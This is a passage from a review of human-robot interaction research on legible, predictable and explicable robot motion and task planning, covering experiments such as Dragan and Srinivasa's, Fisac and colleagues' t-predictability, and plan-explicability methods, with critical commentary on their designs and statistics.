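People tended to rate the exaggerated reach as both more legible and more predictable than the direct one. Dragan and colleagues had expected the result for legibility, but they had thought people would find the direct reach more predictable. The two ratings were closely related, with a correlation of 0.91. Participants called the exaggerated reach natural, direct or even efficient. Some called the direct reach inefficient, and some wrongly remembered it as heading for the other cup at first.

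The researchers call this rationalization. In their view, people found one motion easier to work with and then concluded it was what they would have expected. The questionnaire could not distinguish this from an expectation people already had, because they filled it in after seeing the motion. The video study avoided this problem by having people draw the path they expected before they watched anything.

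Dragan and colleagues tested this explanation in an online follow-up with 16 people, who did not have to infer the goal. Participants saw a motion from the practice round, were asked to think about how the robot would reach for the cup in the test situation, and then watched videos of both reaches. About 70% of the choices favored the direct reach as the better match, which supports the idea that needing to infer the goal had changed people's judgment.

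The support is modest. The reported p-value of 0.0251 matches a one-sided test of 22 choices out of 32, so each person probably chose twice. Two choices by the same person are not independent, and 11 people out of 16 would not have been a significant majority. Unlike in the original study, people in the follow-up watched videos instead of working beside the robot, and they had just seen an example of predictable motion. Either change could have made the direct reach look more normal.

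If the explanation is right, designers have less reason to worry that legible motion will seem strange, because a person who needs the information may not notice that the robot is taking a detour. The motion could still look odd to a bystander, or to a coworker who already knows which cup comes next.

### How the design affects the results

The comparison with functional motion overstates the harm that such motion usually does. Random sampling gives a different path each time, so the researchers generated a small set and chose the path with the lowest legibility score, because they wanted to study cases in which functional motion happens to mislead people. The result shows how much harm functional motion can do, but not how much an average sampled path would do. This choice does not affect the comparison between legible and predictable motion.

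All the paths took the same time, which isolates the effect of their shape but means that the arm moved faster along the longer, legible path. A robot already at its speed limit could not do that. If the arm moved at the same speed on both paths and the legible one were 11% longer, like the moderate swing in the worked example, someone who recognized the goal at the same point along the path would save about 26% of the coordination time instead of 33%.

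The scene was nearly ideal for exaggerated motion. At the third order only two cups remained, so the arm could move away from the wrong one without approaching another. People also knew they had to guess which cup the arm was reaching for, and the researchers had asked them to say it aloud, whereas someone in a real kitchen might not be watching the arm.

The sample was small, and each person provided one test measurement per type of motion, always for the same cup in the same position. The consistency across people makes it unlikely that the shorter coordination time was due to chance, but it does not show that the 33% figure would hold for another arm or another arrangement of cups. The practice round did not favor the type of motion with the shorter coordination time, because the robot moved predictably in that round.

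### A similar task with different results

Chang, Gutierrez and colleagues (2018) ran the closest later experiment, in *Effects of Integrated Intent Recognition and Communication on Human-Robot Collaboration*. They also tested 18 people in person, all university students, and used the same legibility score to generate the motion. The person picked up a cup on one side of the table and the robot took one from the other side. The robot then moved toward one of two bins, and the person had to pour their cup into the same one. In half the conditions, the robot could also detect which cup the person was reaching for before they grasped it.

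Legible motion had only a marginal effect on how soon people began moving toward a bin (p just under 0.09) and no significant effect on how long they then took to start pouring. People's ratings favored legible motion more clearly than in the tea experiment. When the robot moved legibly, they judged the team more fluent and thought the robot was more capable and contributed more. Of the 14 people who said one program was significantly better than the rest, 11 chose one with legible motion.

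Chang and colleagues noticed that many participants timed their pouring to coincide with the robot's rather than trying to finish quickly. These participants had little reason to rush to the bin, even after recognizing which one it was, so the time until they acted is a poor measure of when they understood. The tea experiment reduced this problem by also asking people to name the cup aloud.

The benefit of legible motion also depended on whether the robot anticipated the person's choice. People and robot spent more of the task moving at the same time when the motion was legible, but only if the robot did not anticipate the choice. A robot that starts sooner can give the person useful information sooner, even if it takes a direct path.

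### Straight paths against curved ones

Researchers now often treat it as settled that legible motion conveys a robot's intent better. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, a 2025 paper, cites earlier work as having verified this and lists studies linking legible motion to greater comfort and trust. Experiments comparing different ways of making a robot legible have given more mixed results.

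The best-known counterexample is *An Experimental Study for Identifying Features of Legible Manipulator Paths* (Zhao, Shome and colleagues, 2016). Thirty people sat near a Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot, with a row of 15 colored cups between them and the robot. Each person watched the robot make 150 eight-second reaches, each for one of ten of the cups. They turned a pointer toward the cup they thought the arm was heading for, and could change their guess as it moved. The researchers recorded when the pointer settled on the correct cup.

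The study compared five kinds of path. In two, the hand moved in a straight line, either pointing at the target all the way or pointing down at the table. In the third, the hand pointed at the target but followed an exaggerated curve. The fourth was an overhead approach, common in factories, and the fifth was the path that changed the robot's joint angles the least.

People settled on the right cup soonest when the hand moved straight and pointed at the target. They took longer with the exaggerated curve, and generally longest with the path that required the least joint movement. That path is efficient for the motors, but the hand often overshot the cup and came back. People evidently look for a different kind of efficiency.

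The straight path had a better average than the curved one throughout, but the difference was not significant in any of the researchers' pairwise comparisons. Later papers nevertheless cite this experiment as showing that straight motion beats curved motion. The experiment does show that exaggeration brought no benefit in this scene. The evidence that the hand's direction matters is firmer. The two straight paths took the hand through the same positions, and people identified the correct cup significantly sooner when the hand pointed at it.

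Zhao and colleagues suggest that the curve failed to help because the table was crowded. As with the middle goal of three, a swing away from one cup can look like a reach for another. The result counts against exaggeration as a general rule, but it is not a clean test of Dragan and Srinivasa's planner, which would not have chosen a large swing for a cup with neighbors on both sides.

People improved with practice, most of all on the path with the least joint movement. But even after seeing each recording three times, they still inferred the goal less well from that path than from the straight, pointing reach. A robot that plans a new path for every reach would give them even less chance to learn.

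### When exaggeration made guesses worse

*Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions* (Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues, 2018) used only two objects, so crowding can't explain its results. The study began with people instead of robots. Fourteen participants reached for one of two bottles, sometimes while the experimenter ignored them and sometimes while he watched and they tried to make their target clear. When they were trying to communicate, their reaches took longer (750 milliseconds on average, up from 650), and their hands opened widest earlier in the movement. Many changed their grasp, for example by taking the bottle from the top, but few noticeably exaggerated the path of their reach.

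The researchers then gave a simulated robot arm every combination of four cues: a slower reach, an earlier opening of the hand, a changed grasp and an exaggerated path. Thirty people watched the resulting 96 videos and stopped each one when they were sure of the target. Their score was the fraction of the video that had played, so lower was better, and a wrong guess counted as the whole video.

| Cues in the robot's reach | Average score |
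|---|---|
| None | 0.53 |
| Exaggerated path | 0.63 |
| Changed grasp | 0.52 |
| Exaggerated path and changed grasp | 0.49 |
| Slower reach and changed grasp | 0.46 |
| All four | 0.44 |

Exaggeration made people's guesses clearly worse unless the hand also changed its grasp. The scores probably make slower reaches look a little better than they are, because reaction time takes up a smaller fraction of a longer video.

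Kebüde and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the failure. People watched through a single camera on the far side of the table, which made depth hard to judge, and the robot exaggerated its motion only sideways. The researchers had also modeled the robot's reach on one participant's movements instead of calculating how an observer would interpret it.

The robot's build matters too. In *Evaluating intent-expressive robot arm motion*, Bodden, Rakita and colleagues (2016) compared competing methods in several experiments and found that which method worked best depended on the arm's design and on how they measured success. Kebüde and colleagues summarize the same work as showing that simple or straight motions can convey intent as well as exaggerated ones, depending on how humanlike the robot is.

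### Ten legibility scores on the same clips

Most of these experiments test a method by comparing the best path it generates with one or two others. Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, point out that comparing ten methods in pairs would take 45 experiments, and that a method that does better on one movement may do worse elsewhere in the robot's workspace.

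To separate the paths from the methods, the researchers instead designed eight reaches by hand, filmed a real arm performing them toward one of three objects, and cut each film at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the movement. About 80 people per reach, 640 in total, guessed the target at all four points. Each clip's human legibility rating was the share of guesses that were correct. The researchers then scored the same clips with ten published formulas from six papers. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, where 1 means a formula put the clips in the same order as people did and 0 means no relation.

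Most correlations were around 0.5 in size, so the formulas were only moderately related to how well people guessed the goal. The formula that did clearly best relied on people's own guesses, which a formula is supposed to make unnecessary. Several formulas had negative correlations because they penalized long paths, and people guess better after seeing more of the movement, when the path is longer.

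That explanation also casts doubt on the positive correlations. A clip showing 75% of a reach is usually easier to judge than one showing 25%, so a formula that measured only how far the arm had moved would agree with people to some extent. But a planner choosing between two complete paths needs a formula that can compare them at the same stage, and a correlation across all the clips doesn't separate that ability from tracking how far the arm has moved.

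Wallkotter and colleagues recommend one of the formulas that did not need human guesses, which comes from *A flexible optimization-based method for synthesizing intent-expressive robot arm motion* (Bodden, Rakita and colleagues, 2018). It favors motion in which the hand's direction of travel matches the direction of the goal. Unlike Dragan and Srinivasa's formula, its score does not depend on the alternative goals. Its good performance fits with the success of the straight, pointing reach on Baxter's crowded table. People may judge where a hand is heading partly by extending its current direction, without comparing how efficiently the motion would reach each goal.

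Wallkotter and colleagues also had 102 people watch a simulated arm stop halfway toward one of four cubes, seen from one of three angles. People found the same motion easier to interpret from some angles than from others, but almost all the formulas gave it the same score from every angle. One exception, a 2016 extension of Dragan and Srinivasa's method, first calculates how the path looks from the observer's position. In this scene, Dragan and Srinivasa's original formula rated a straight path as more legible than the alternative, but people found the alternative easier to interpret. The experiment compared only two motions, so this is a single wrong choice.

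The researchers did not tune any formula to their scenes, and some might do better with tuning. But a designer putting a robot in a new kitchen would also start with untuned formulas, and would need to know where people will stand and which objects they will consider.

### Experiments with physical arms since 2025

No larger repeat of the tea experiment seems to have appeared by late 2026. Recent studies in which people are in front of a physical robot mostly examine related questions.

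In *Examining the legibility of humanoid robot arm movements in a pointing task*, Lúčny, Antonj and colleagues (2025) seated 28 people in front of NICO, a small humanoid robot, with a touchscreen between them. The robot moved its arm in a straight line toward one of seven unmarked points and stopped after 60% or 80% of the distance. In some trials it also turned its head toward the point, and in others it turned only its head. People then had two seconds to touch where they thought the movement would end.

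People's guesses missed by an average of 121 millimeters after the shorter movements and 85 millimeters after the longer ones. They guessed more accurately from the robot's head than from 60% of the arm movement, but less accurately than from 80%. They were most accurate when they saw both head and arm, and fastest when they saw only the head. The head-only trials always came first, so some of the differences may reflect practice or tiredness. Still, seeing both improved accuracy by a large amount at both distances. This suggests that a robot with a recognizable head may not need much of a detour, since it can look at its target while reaching directly.

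When the arm moved sideways, people also tended to guess a target too far in that direction. If they do the same at a crowded table, an arm that swings wide will lead them to guess a cup beyond the right one. Zhao and colleagues suspected that their curved paths had this effect.

*Movement Information from a Robotic Effector Influences Human Performance During Object Handovers*, an exploratory study from 2025, looks at people taking an object from a robot. The person already knows which object it is, but must see how it will be turned in order to grip it. The study examined how people's movements changed depending on how early the robot's motion revealed this orientation. This comes closer to measuring whether people work better than asking them to guess the robot's goal does.

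In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, 15 people used a game controller to steer a real robot arm toward one of two boxes 8 centimeters apart, while the robot helped and used its motion to show which box it had inferred they wanted. The researchers compared legible with standard assistance by asking people how intuitive the robot was and how well they had collaborated with it, and by measuring their effort at the controls. They did not stop the arm midway to ask what people had understood, because this would have disrupted the task and could have been unsafe. The experiment can therefore show whether people liked the help and needed less effort with it, but not whether they recognized the robot's inference sooner.

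## Can a robot's first steps reveal the rest of its plan?

In most of the experiments so far, people had to work out which object the robot was after. In many shared tasks, they already know what the robot is trying to achieve but not the order in which it will do things. If a robot is clearing five objects from a table, a person helping has to pick one that the robot won't be reaching for at the same moment. Legible motion shows which object comes next but gives little information about the ones after it.

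Fisac and colleagues addressed this problem in work they presented in 2016. They define the t-predictability of a plan as the probability that an observer who knows the task and has seen the first t actions correctly infers the rest:

t-predictability = P(a_{t+1}, …, a_T | S, G, a_1, …, a_t)

Here a_1 to a_T are the plan's actions in order, S is the starting situation and G is the overall goal, which the observer knows. If t is 0, the observer has to guess the whole plan, and the measure is the same as ordinary predictability.

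If the observer expects a noisily rational robot, the formula becomes:

t-predictability = exp(−β × cost of the remaining actions) / (sum of exp(−β × cost) over every possible way to finish)

A plan therefore scores well if its ending has a much lower cost than any other ending available from that point. The formula leaves out the cost of the first t actions because the observer has already seen them and they are the same whichever way the robot finishes.

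A planner for legible motion starts with a goal and looks for a movement that conveys it. With t-predictability, the planner chooses both the opening and the remainder that the opening should convey. It can take each possible opening, find the most efficient way to finish from there, and calculate how probable the observer would find that ending. Then it picks the opening whose ending is easiest to guess. Fisac and colleagues give the example of cooking with a household robot. When the robot picks up a knife, legibility helps a person infer that it will slice vegetables, and t-predictability helps them infer which vegetable it will cut after the first.

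The measure is also stricter than explicability, which only requires a plan to resemble one the person would have expected, and there may be several such plans. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on planning, therefore describes behavior as predictable when it reduces the number of ways the person thinks the robot might complete its plan.

### Five targets and two ways to begin

Fisac and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that has to visit five targets. On the shortest route, it goes to target 5 first. Target 4 is then the obvious next stop, but the order of targets 1, 2 and 3 is still unclear. If the robot starts with target 1 instead, people can be fairly sure it will continue with 2, 3, 4 and 5.

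An invented layout with the same structure illustrates the arithmetic. Targets 1 to 4 form a diamond with sides of 2.5, at (2, −1.5), (4, 0), (2, 1.5) and (0, 0). Target 5 is outside the diamond at (−2, 0), 2 units from target 4, and the robot starts at (−0.5, −1.5).

The shortest route, 11.6 long, goes to target 5, then target 4, then around the diamond. But the robot can go around the diamond in either direction, and two other orders are only 0.5 longer. With β at 1, weighting all 24 possible endings gives the robot's actual ending a probability of 24%. Starting with target 1 lengthens the route by 3%, to 12.0, but the best ending is then 1.8 shorter than any other and has a probability of 52%.

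With β at 2, these figures become 35% and 90%. The probability after the shortest route's first step cannot exceed 50%, however strictly the observer expects efficiency, because two endings are equally short.

The layout also shows a weakness in the formula. Because the layout is symmetrical, starting with target 3 also gives 52%, even though that route is 15% longer than the shortest one. A planner that used only this formula could therefore choose the longer route, and the more steps the observer is assumed to see, the more waste the planner can ignore.

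Fisac and colleagues extend the idea to continuous motion using the bowl approximation described earlier for legible motion, in which the cost rises around the lowest-cost path. The observer can guess the rest of the movement most easily if the bowl is steep, because any other way of finishing would then have a much higher cost. A robot choosing between two passages would therefore take the narrower one.

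### Adding up only the cheapest endings

The sum in the formula covers every way to finish. Four remaining targets can be visited in 24 orders, and 15 in about 1.3 trillion. An ending's weight falls exponentially with its cost, so high-cost endings add almost nothing to the sum. Fisac and colleagues therefore propose summing over only a chosen number of the lowest-cost endings.

Their tasks are versions of the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of places. An existing method finds the shortest few routes without listing every possible one. It divides the possible routes into groups and calculates, for each group, a length that all its routes must equal or exceed. If that length is greater than those of the best few routes found so far, the method discards the group. Otherwise it divides the group again.

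In the invented layout, summing over only the four most efficient endings gives 31% and 66% instead of 24% and 52%. Both figures are too high, but the clearer opening still scores higher, so the planner still chooses it. Fisac and colleagues compared exact and approximate planning on 270 random layouts. The two methods chose the same route in 242 layouts when planning for one observed step and in 263 when planning for two. Where they disagreed, the approximate choice averaged 99% of the best possible t-predictability and never fell below 89.5%.

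The shortcut was hardly necessary in the experiments, which had at most six targets and so at most 720 possible orders. The researchers also expect few remaining steps in real use, because people can't reason about long sequences.

### Guessing the order online

Fisac and colleagues recruited 242 people through Mechanical Turk for the online experiment and excluded 42 who failed attention checks, leaving 200. People watched a robot visit zero, one or two of five or six targets. The robot then paused, and they clicked on the remaining targets in the order they expected the robot to visit them. Each person saw the same number of steps every time, but watched three robots of different colors, which planned for t = 0 (the shortest route), t = 1 and t = 2.

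The model predicted people's accuracy well. Across layouts, planners and numbers of steps seen, the correlation between the predicted and actual share of correct guesses was 0.87 (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 0.91). The researchers had set β to 1 beforehand rather than fitting it to the answers. Some of the agreement may come from the design, though. After seeing two of five targets, a person has only six possible orders left, down from 120 at the start, so any sensible model would predict better guesses after two steps.

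People guessed most accurately when the planner's t equaled the number of steps they had seen. Before seeing any steps, they guessed best with the shortest route, and after one step they guessed best with the robot that had planned for one. After two steps they guessed best with the robot that had planned for two, but its lead over the robot that had planned for one was not statistically significant (p = 0.56).

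People also disliked how the robot that planned for two steps behaved. One person who saw fewer than two steps wrote, "I want to beat this robot against a wall." Among those who saw both steps, some found the robot easy to predict, while others called it misleading or complained about its strange starting points. They guessed slightly better with this robot than with the one that planned for one step, but they did not prefer it.

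The openings are odd because the formula ignores how inefficient the first t moves are, so a planner with t = 2 can use two moves just to make the rest of the plan clear. Someone who had to guess those moves could not have predicted them. Fisac and colleagues suspect that a weighted combination of several values of t would work best, but they did not test one.

People who saw at least one step gave mostly good reviews to the robot that chose its route so that the first step would help them predict the rest, and several described it as sensible or humanlike. They gave poor reviews to the robot that took the shortest route. It did not look efficient to them when they had to predict its next steps, and one person compared it to a dysfunctional computer.

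### Jamming sensors with a toy robot

The in-person study tested whether better guesses help people act. Fourteen people from the Berkeley community worked with a wheeled robot that drove to five circles projected on the floor. They used a smartphone to steer a small toy robot, and had to "jam" the sensors at the third, fourth and fifth circles before the larger robot got there. If the larger robot reached an active sensor, the trial failed. Each person did four trials with a robot that took the shortest route and four with one that planned for t = 1.

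People completed significantly more trials with the t = 1 robot (p < 0.001) and more often jammed the sensors in the right order (p < 0.01). Twelve of the 14 participants preferred it, a split that would occur by chance about 1% of the time. Participants also rated the collaboration with it 0.87 points higher on average. The published results include the statistical tests but not the success rates, so it is hard to tell how large the practical gain was.

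The longer route may also have helped by giving people a little more time to steer the toy into place. But extra time would not explain why they chose the right order more often, so better prediction probably accounts for at least part of the gain.

For the online experiment, the researchers picked 15 layouts where the theory predicted large gains, which makes the benefit look bigger than it would in a typical scene. For the in-person study, they used four of these, balancing layouts where online participants had done better with the t = 1 robot against layouts where they had done better with the shortest route or equally well with both. This balance makes the in-person result more convincing, despite the small sample.

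Both experiments suited the observer model unusually well. Distance was an obvious measure of efficiency, and the targets could be visited in any order, whereas a cook has to peel an onion before slicing it. Online participants had also just practiced finding the quickest route, so they were already thinking about efficiency. The in-person sessions took about half an hour, which is too short to show whether people would have learned to predict the robot that took the shortest route. Steering a toy by phone is slower and safer than reaching into a robot's workspace, so the study provides little evidence about close physical collaboration.

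A designer also has to choose t. The right value depends on when the person needs to act, and the person may look up after one step or after three. In *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, an overview of this and related work, Dragan (2017) argues that clarity should follow from solving the whole interaction well, instead of being a separate objective, but notes that this takes more computation.

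The same overview describes an online experiment in which 234 people shared a route-visiting task with a robot. Teams finished significantly faster when the robot recalculated its plan after each target the person reached than when it stuck to its original plan. But replanning can undermine t-predictability, because the robot may abandon the order that its first step revealed.

### Later tests in mazes, teams and block building

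Lepers, Thomas and colleagues (2024) object in *How to Exhibit More Predictable Behaviors* that guessing the rest of a plan makes little sense when actions have uncertain results, as on a slippery floor. The number of possible plans also grows exponentially with their length. In their model, an observer guesses only the robot's next move at each step, and the planner minimizes the expected number of wrong guesses over the whole route. In a maze, the robot therefore prefers corridors to open rooms. If it has to cross a room, it heads for a wall near the exit and follows it.

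Twenty people took part in a test of the planner, and one was excluded for very slow responses. Participants pressed an arrow key to guess every move a robot made through seven mazes. One robot chose at random among equally short moves, and another always took the shortest route but broke ties by consistently preferring certain directions. The table gives totals for the seven mazes and the average response time.

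| How the robot chose its moves | Moves | Errors the model predicted | Errors people made | Time per guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route, random ties | 189 | 28.5 | 30.5 | 499 ms |
| Shortest route, consistent ties | 189 | 24.0 | 16.4 | 400 ms |
| Planned to be predictable | 192 | 13.8 | 9.7 | 335 ms |

The predictable robot did best overall, with a route less than 2% longer. But its lead over the robot with consistent habits came from the largest maze, which had many small rooms. There, people made 2.3 errors with the predictable robot and 10.1 with the consistent one. Over the other six mazes combined, the consistent robot did slightly better, because people quickly learned its preferences, an effect the model did not include. In a simple setting, a robot might become predictable just by always breaking ties in the same way.

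People had trouble with the opening moves here too, making most of their errors with the predictable robot near the start. Several said its first choice surprised them. After a surprise, they often guessed the next move wrong as well, apparently because they had been planning several moves ahead. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) extends the approach to observers who see only part of what the robot does, and tests it on benchmark problems.

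*Encouraging Human Interaction with Robot Teams* (Habibian and Losey, 2022) applies a similar principle to dividing up work. Its software chooses who does what and how the robots move to show it, looking for the division that is easiest to convey. Eleven people sat beside two robot arms that were clearing three tennis balls from a table, and pressed a button when they knew which ball was theirs. They were right more often with this method than with one that planned for efficiency, but no faster, and they preferred working with it. The comparison favored the new method, because the researchers deliberately picked efficient divisions that were hard to infer from the robots' motion. With the new method, people also often had to reach across the table, because the ball there was the easiest to indicate.

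In tasks like these, the robot still needs a cost function that matches what people expect. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* calls the usual assumption that robot and observer share a cost function "convenient but restrictive", and proposes estimating people's expectations from their demonstrations and corrections. For handling objects, a cost based on distance alone is unlikely to be enough. Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026), in *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, asked 60 people to infer goals and actions from scenes of block building. A model of a noisily rational builder matched their answers closely when it simulated gravity as well as movement, and less well without the physics. Pulling out one block, for example, can let the blocks above it fall into place, which makes an odd-looking first move efficient. The experiment tested how people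 interpret plans, and no robot has yet used the model to choose a clearer order for its own actions.

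## How do task planners account for what a person expects?

People can usually guess that a robot crossing a room will take a short path. They have more trouble predicting how it will restock a storeroom or make lunch, because they may not know which actions it can perform or how difficult each one is for the robot.

Software for such tasks usually represents the world as a list of facts, such as "the parcel is in the hall" or "the door is locked". Each action has preconditions (facts that must hold before the robot can perform it), effects (facts that it changes) and a cost. Given the starting facts and a goal, a symbolic planner searches for the sequence of actions that achieves the goal with the lowest total cost. Researchers often write these problems in a standard language called PDDL, so that one planner can handle many kinds of task.

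### Two models of the same robot

*Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2015) uses two models of the robot. One describes what the robot can actually do and how much effort each action takes. The other, the observer model, describes what the person believes the robot can do. In the paper's example, a robot that has to darken a bright room could adjust the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs. If the robot has trouble moving around, breaking the bulbs might be easiest, but a person who didn't know about the trouble would be baffled.

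Explicability is how closely a plan matches a plan the person would have expected from the robot. To balance it against efficiency, the planner minimizes a sum:

cost of the plan + α × distance from the expected plan

The cost comes from the robot's own model, and the expected plan comes from the person's model. The weight α sets how much extra cost the robot will accept to match the person's expectations.

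Suppose a robot in a hall has to leave a parcel in the storeroom next door. The connecting door is locked, but the person watching thinks it is open. They expect three actions: go to the door, go through it and put the parcel down. The robot's shortest plan has five: go to the lobby, go to the yard, go to the loading bay, enter the storeroom from there and put the parcel down. To the person, the robot seems to be carrying the parcel out of the building.

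The robot can also unlock the door, but this costs 4 because its gripper is slow with the keypad. Going to the door, unlocking it, going through and putting the parcel down costs 7 in total.

A simple measure of the distance between two plans is the fraction of their distinct actions that appear in only one of them. The route through the yard and the expected plan contain seven distinct actions between them and share only one, so their distance is 6/7, or 0.86. The plan that unlocks the door is closer to the expected plan, at a distance of 1/4, or 0.25. With α at 1, the sums are 5.86 for the yard and 7.25 for the door, so the robot goes through the yard. With α at 5, they are 9.29 and 8.25, so the robot unlocks the door. The choice changes when α is about 3.3.

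The plan the person expects would have a cost of only 3, but the robot can't carry it out, so the planner needs both models. If the robot had no way to unlock the door, every plan would look odd, and it might do better to tell the person about the lock. Unlocking the door also shows the person that it was locked. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that a plan can start or stop making sense as the person sees more of it.

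### Learning from the labels people give

A designer rarely knows what a person believes about a robot, so Zhang and colleagues estimate the distance from examples instead of writing down the person's model. They assume that people make sense of a plan by linking its actions to larger tasks, such as "collect" or "store". A labeler watches the plan one action at a time and names the task each action seems to serve, or leaves the label blank if the action makes no sense. The plan's explicability is the share of its actions that have a label. If someone watching the storeroom robot could make sense of only the last two of its five actions, the score would be 0.4.

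The labelers also name the task they expect next. This measures predictability for the next task only, whereas t-predictability covers the rest of the plan. A conditional random field, a statistical model for labeling sequences, learns from these examples to predict how people would label a new plan. The planner uses these predictions to guide its search.

Zhang and colleagues first tested this on a simulated rover that collected resources and made observations. A software rule replaced the human labelers, and hidden errands made some of the rover's movements look aimless. The predicted scores were mostly between half and one and a half times the correct ones. Despite this wide margin, the planner found plans with better scores. Its plans averaged 24.6 steps when it took predictability into account, compared with 23.1 for an ordinary planner.

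For a test with people, the researchers filmed a real robot building towers from blocks. The heavy blocks took more effort to lift but looked the same as the light ones. In one problem, the robot's lowest-effort plan left a heavy block where it was and put two light ones on top of it, which took more actions than a person would expect. The explicable plan moved the heavy block.

Thirteen people recruited on a campus watched two videos for each of eight towers and labeled every action. They could make sense of 97% of the actions in the explicable plans and 78% of those in the most efficient plans. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated the explicable plans 9.65 on average for comprehensibility and the most efficient plans 6.92. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001).

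The gap would probably be smaller in everyday use, because the researchers chose problems in which the most efficient plan was likely to look odd. The only label available was "building tower", so people were mainly judging whether each action helped build the tower. Chakraborti and colleagues object that seeing how an action helps is different from expecting it. A person who sees the storeroom robot entering a code may understand at once what it is doing without having expected it.

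### Measuring the distance from an expected plan

If the designer can write down what people believe, the planner can generate the expected plans itself. *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues, 2016) takes this approach and compares plans in three ways. The first is the measure from the storeroom example, which ignores the order of actions. The second compares causal links, where one action produces a fact that the next one needs. The third compares the situations the two plans pass through, step by step.

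Kulkarni and colleagues also had people mark each action in a plan as explicable or not, because the three distances do not directly measure how odd a plan looks to a person. They then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate a plan's explicability score from the distances. The planner keeps searching after it finds a plan, because one more action can raise or lower the score. For example, an otherwise sensible plan scores lower if the car signals left after it has already parked on the left.

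In a study of a simulated self-driving car, 20 licensed drivers rated 40 plans and answered eight questions about how such a car should behave. The researchers used the majority answers to build a model of what people expect from the car. Ten people then judged new plans for 13 problems, and in all 13 they found the explicable plan better, on average, than the most efficient one. In six problems the explicable plan was just as efficient. For instance, a car changing lanes can signal before it moves over instead of afterward, which takes the same actions in a different order. In the other seven, the explicable plan was less efficient.

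Kulkarni and colleagues also studied a delivery robot that could carry a drink and an electronic device on the same tray. This saved a trip but risked a spill. An expert wrote the model of what a person expects, which penalized sharing the tray, and two people labeled each training plan. Nine others judged illustrated plans for eight new problems. They gave higher scores to plans in which the robot carried the items separately, although these required extra trips.

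Both studies may have measured preferences rather than expectations. People don't want coffee on a laptop, whatever they expect a robot to do, and the drivers' questionnaire asked what the car "should" do, which could mean either. Chakraborti and colleagues raise this problem with both labeling methods, and note that the difference may not matter to the planner. It does matter for coordination, because someone may approve of every step in a plan and still be unable to anticipate the next one. Chakraborti and colleagues also doubt that a model learned from a group will suit each individual.

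### Plans that single out one goal

Explicable planning assumes that the person knows the goal. When they don't, a planner can look for a legible plan, as it would for an arm reaching toward one of two cups. Miura and Zilberstein (2020), in *Maximizing Plan Legibility in Stochastic Environments*, do this for tasks in which actions sometimes fail. They start from a Markov decision process, a standard model in which each action has outcomes with known probabilities and earns a reward, which can be negative.

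The legible Markov decision process adds the observer's belief about the robot's goal to the description of the current situation. The assumed observer expects the robot to be noisily rational and updates the belief about its goal after each action. The robot receives a penalty equal to the distance between that belief and certainty about the true goal. With two goals, the penalty is 0.71 when the observer gives each a 50% probability, and 0.14 when the probability of the true goal reaches 90%. Because the penalty recurs at every step, the robot can lower its total penalty by making its goal clear early.

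The planner has to track the observer's belief because the best action depends on it. For example, once the observer is convinced, the robot doesn't need to take another detour.

In Miura and Zilberstein's example, a robot spells a word by stacking lettered blocks, and each attempt to put one down has a 10% chance of failing. The word could be ARMS or RAMS. Unstacking the S is the most efficient first step for either word, so it doesn't reveal which one the robot is spelling. If the word is ARMS, the legible plan first puts the R on top of the A, which makes RAMS harder to spell.

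A plan optimized only for legibility can be arbitrarily inefficient, or even dangerous. A car programmed only to show that it isn't yielding might fail to brake for the car ahead. Miura and Zilberstein therefore limit how much expected reward the robot may give up at each step. This is easier to compute than a limit on the whole plan, but over ten steps the total loss could reach ten times the limit.

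No people took part in this work, and the published belief curve shows the beliefs of the assumed observer. A follow-up, *Maximizing Legibility in Stochastic Environments* (2021), reports "initial empirical evidence" that people interpret legible behavior better. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025) extends legible decisions to teams. It builds on a variant that rewards each action according to how legible it is.

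### Legible plans from existing planners

*Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, accepted for a 2021 workshop on planning and robotics) shows how to find legible plans without building a special planner, for tasks in which each action's result is certain.

The method begins by asking an existing planner for many different plans that reach the true goal, up to 200 in the tests. It then translates each plan into the observer's model and calculates what the observer would believe after every step. For each candidate goal, it compares two costs:

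R = (cost of the cheapest plan for the goal) / (cost of the cheapest plan for the goal that includes the actions seen so far)

R is 1 if the actions are efficient for a goal and lower if they waste effort. The probability of the actions given the goal is proportional to exp(R/τ), where a smaller τ (tau) means the observer expects stricter efficiency. Suppose the actions so far fit the lowest-cost plan for the true goal but would raise the cost of reaching another goal from 8 to 10. R is 1 for the true goal and 0.8 for the other. With τ at 0.1 and both goals equally likely at first, the observer's belief in the true goal is 88%.

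Finally, the method averages each plan's legibility over its steps, subtracts γ (gamma) times the plan's cost, and picks the plan with the highest score. It calculates legibility in the observer's model but takes the cost from the robot's own. Persiani and Hellström give the example of a robot searching a building for survivors while a commander follows it on a map that shows no obstacles. The legible route crosses some obstacles to stay away from rooms that the commander might think the robot was heading for.

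Tests of the method covered ten problems in each of nine standard planning tasks, with four candidate goals per problem and only simulated observers. The table gives results for five of the tasks when the observer saw everything. The values are relative to the shortest plan, so 1.43 means a legibility score 43% higher or a plan 43% longer.

| Task | Legibility, no cost penalty | Length, no cost penalty | Legibility, γ = 0.01 | Length, γ = 0.01 |
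|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 3.08 | 3.21 | 1.43 | 1.17 |
| Stacking blocks | 2.44 | 6.24 | 1.24 | 2.54 |
| Kitchen | 1.43 | 1.26 | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Moving on a grid | 1.03 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| Intrusion detection | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without the cost penalty, some plans looped because repeating certain actions kept raising the score. A small penalty made logistics plans much more efficient while keeping part of the gain in legibility. Persiani and Hellström write that they could always increase legibility by accepting a longer plan, but in intrusion detection they found no gain when the observer sees everything. On the grid, the robot gave up considerable efficiency for almost no gain in legibility.

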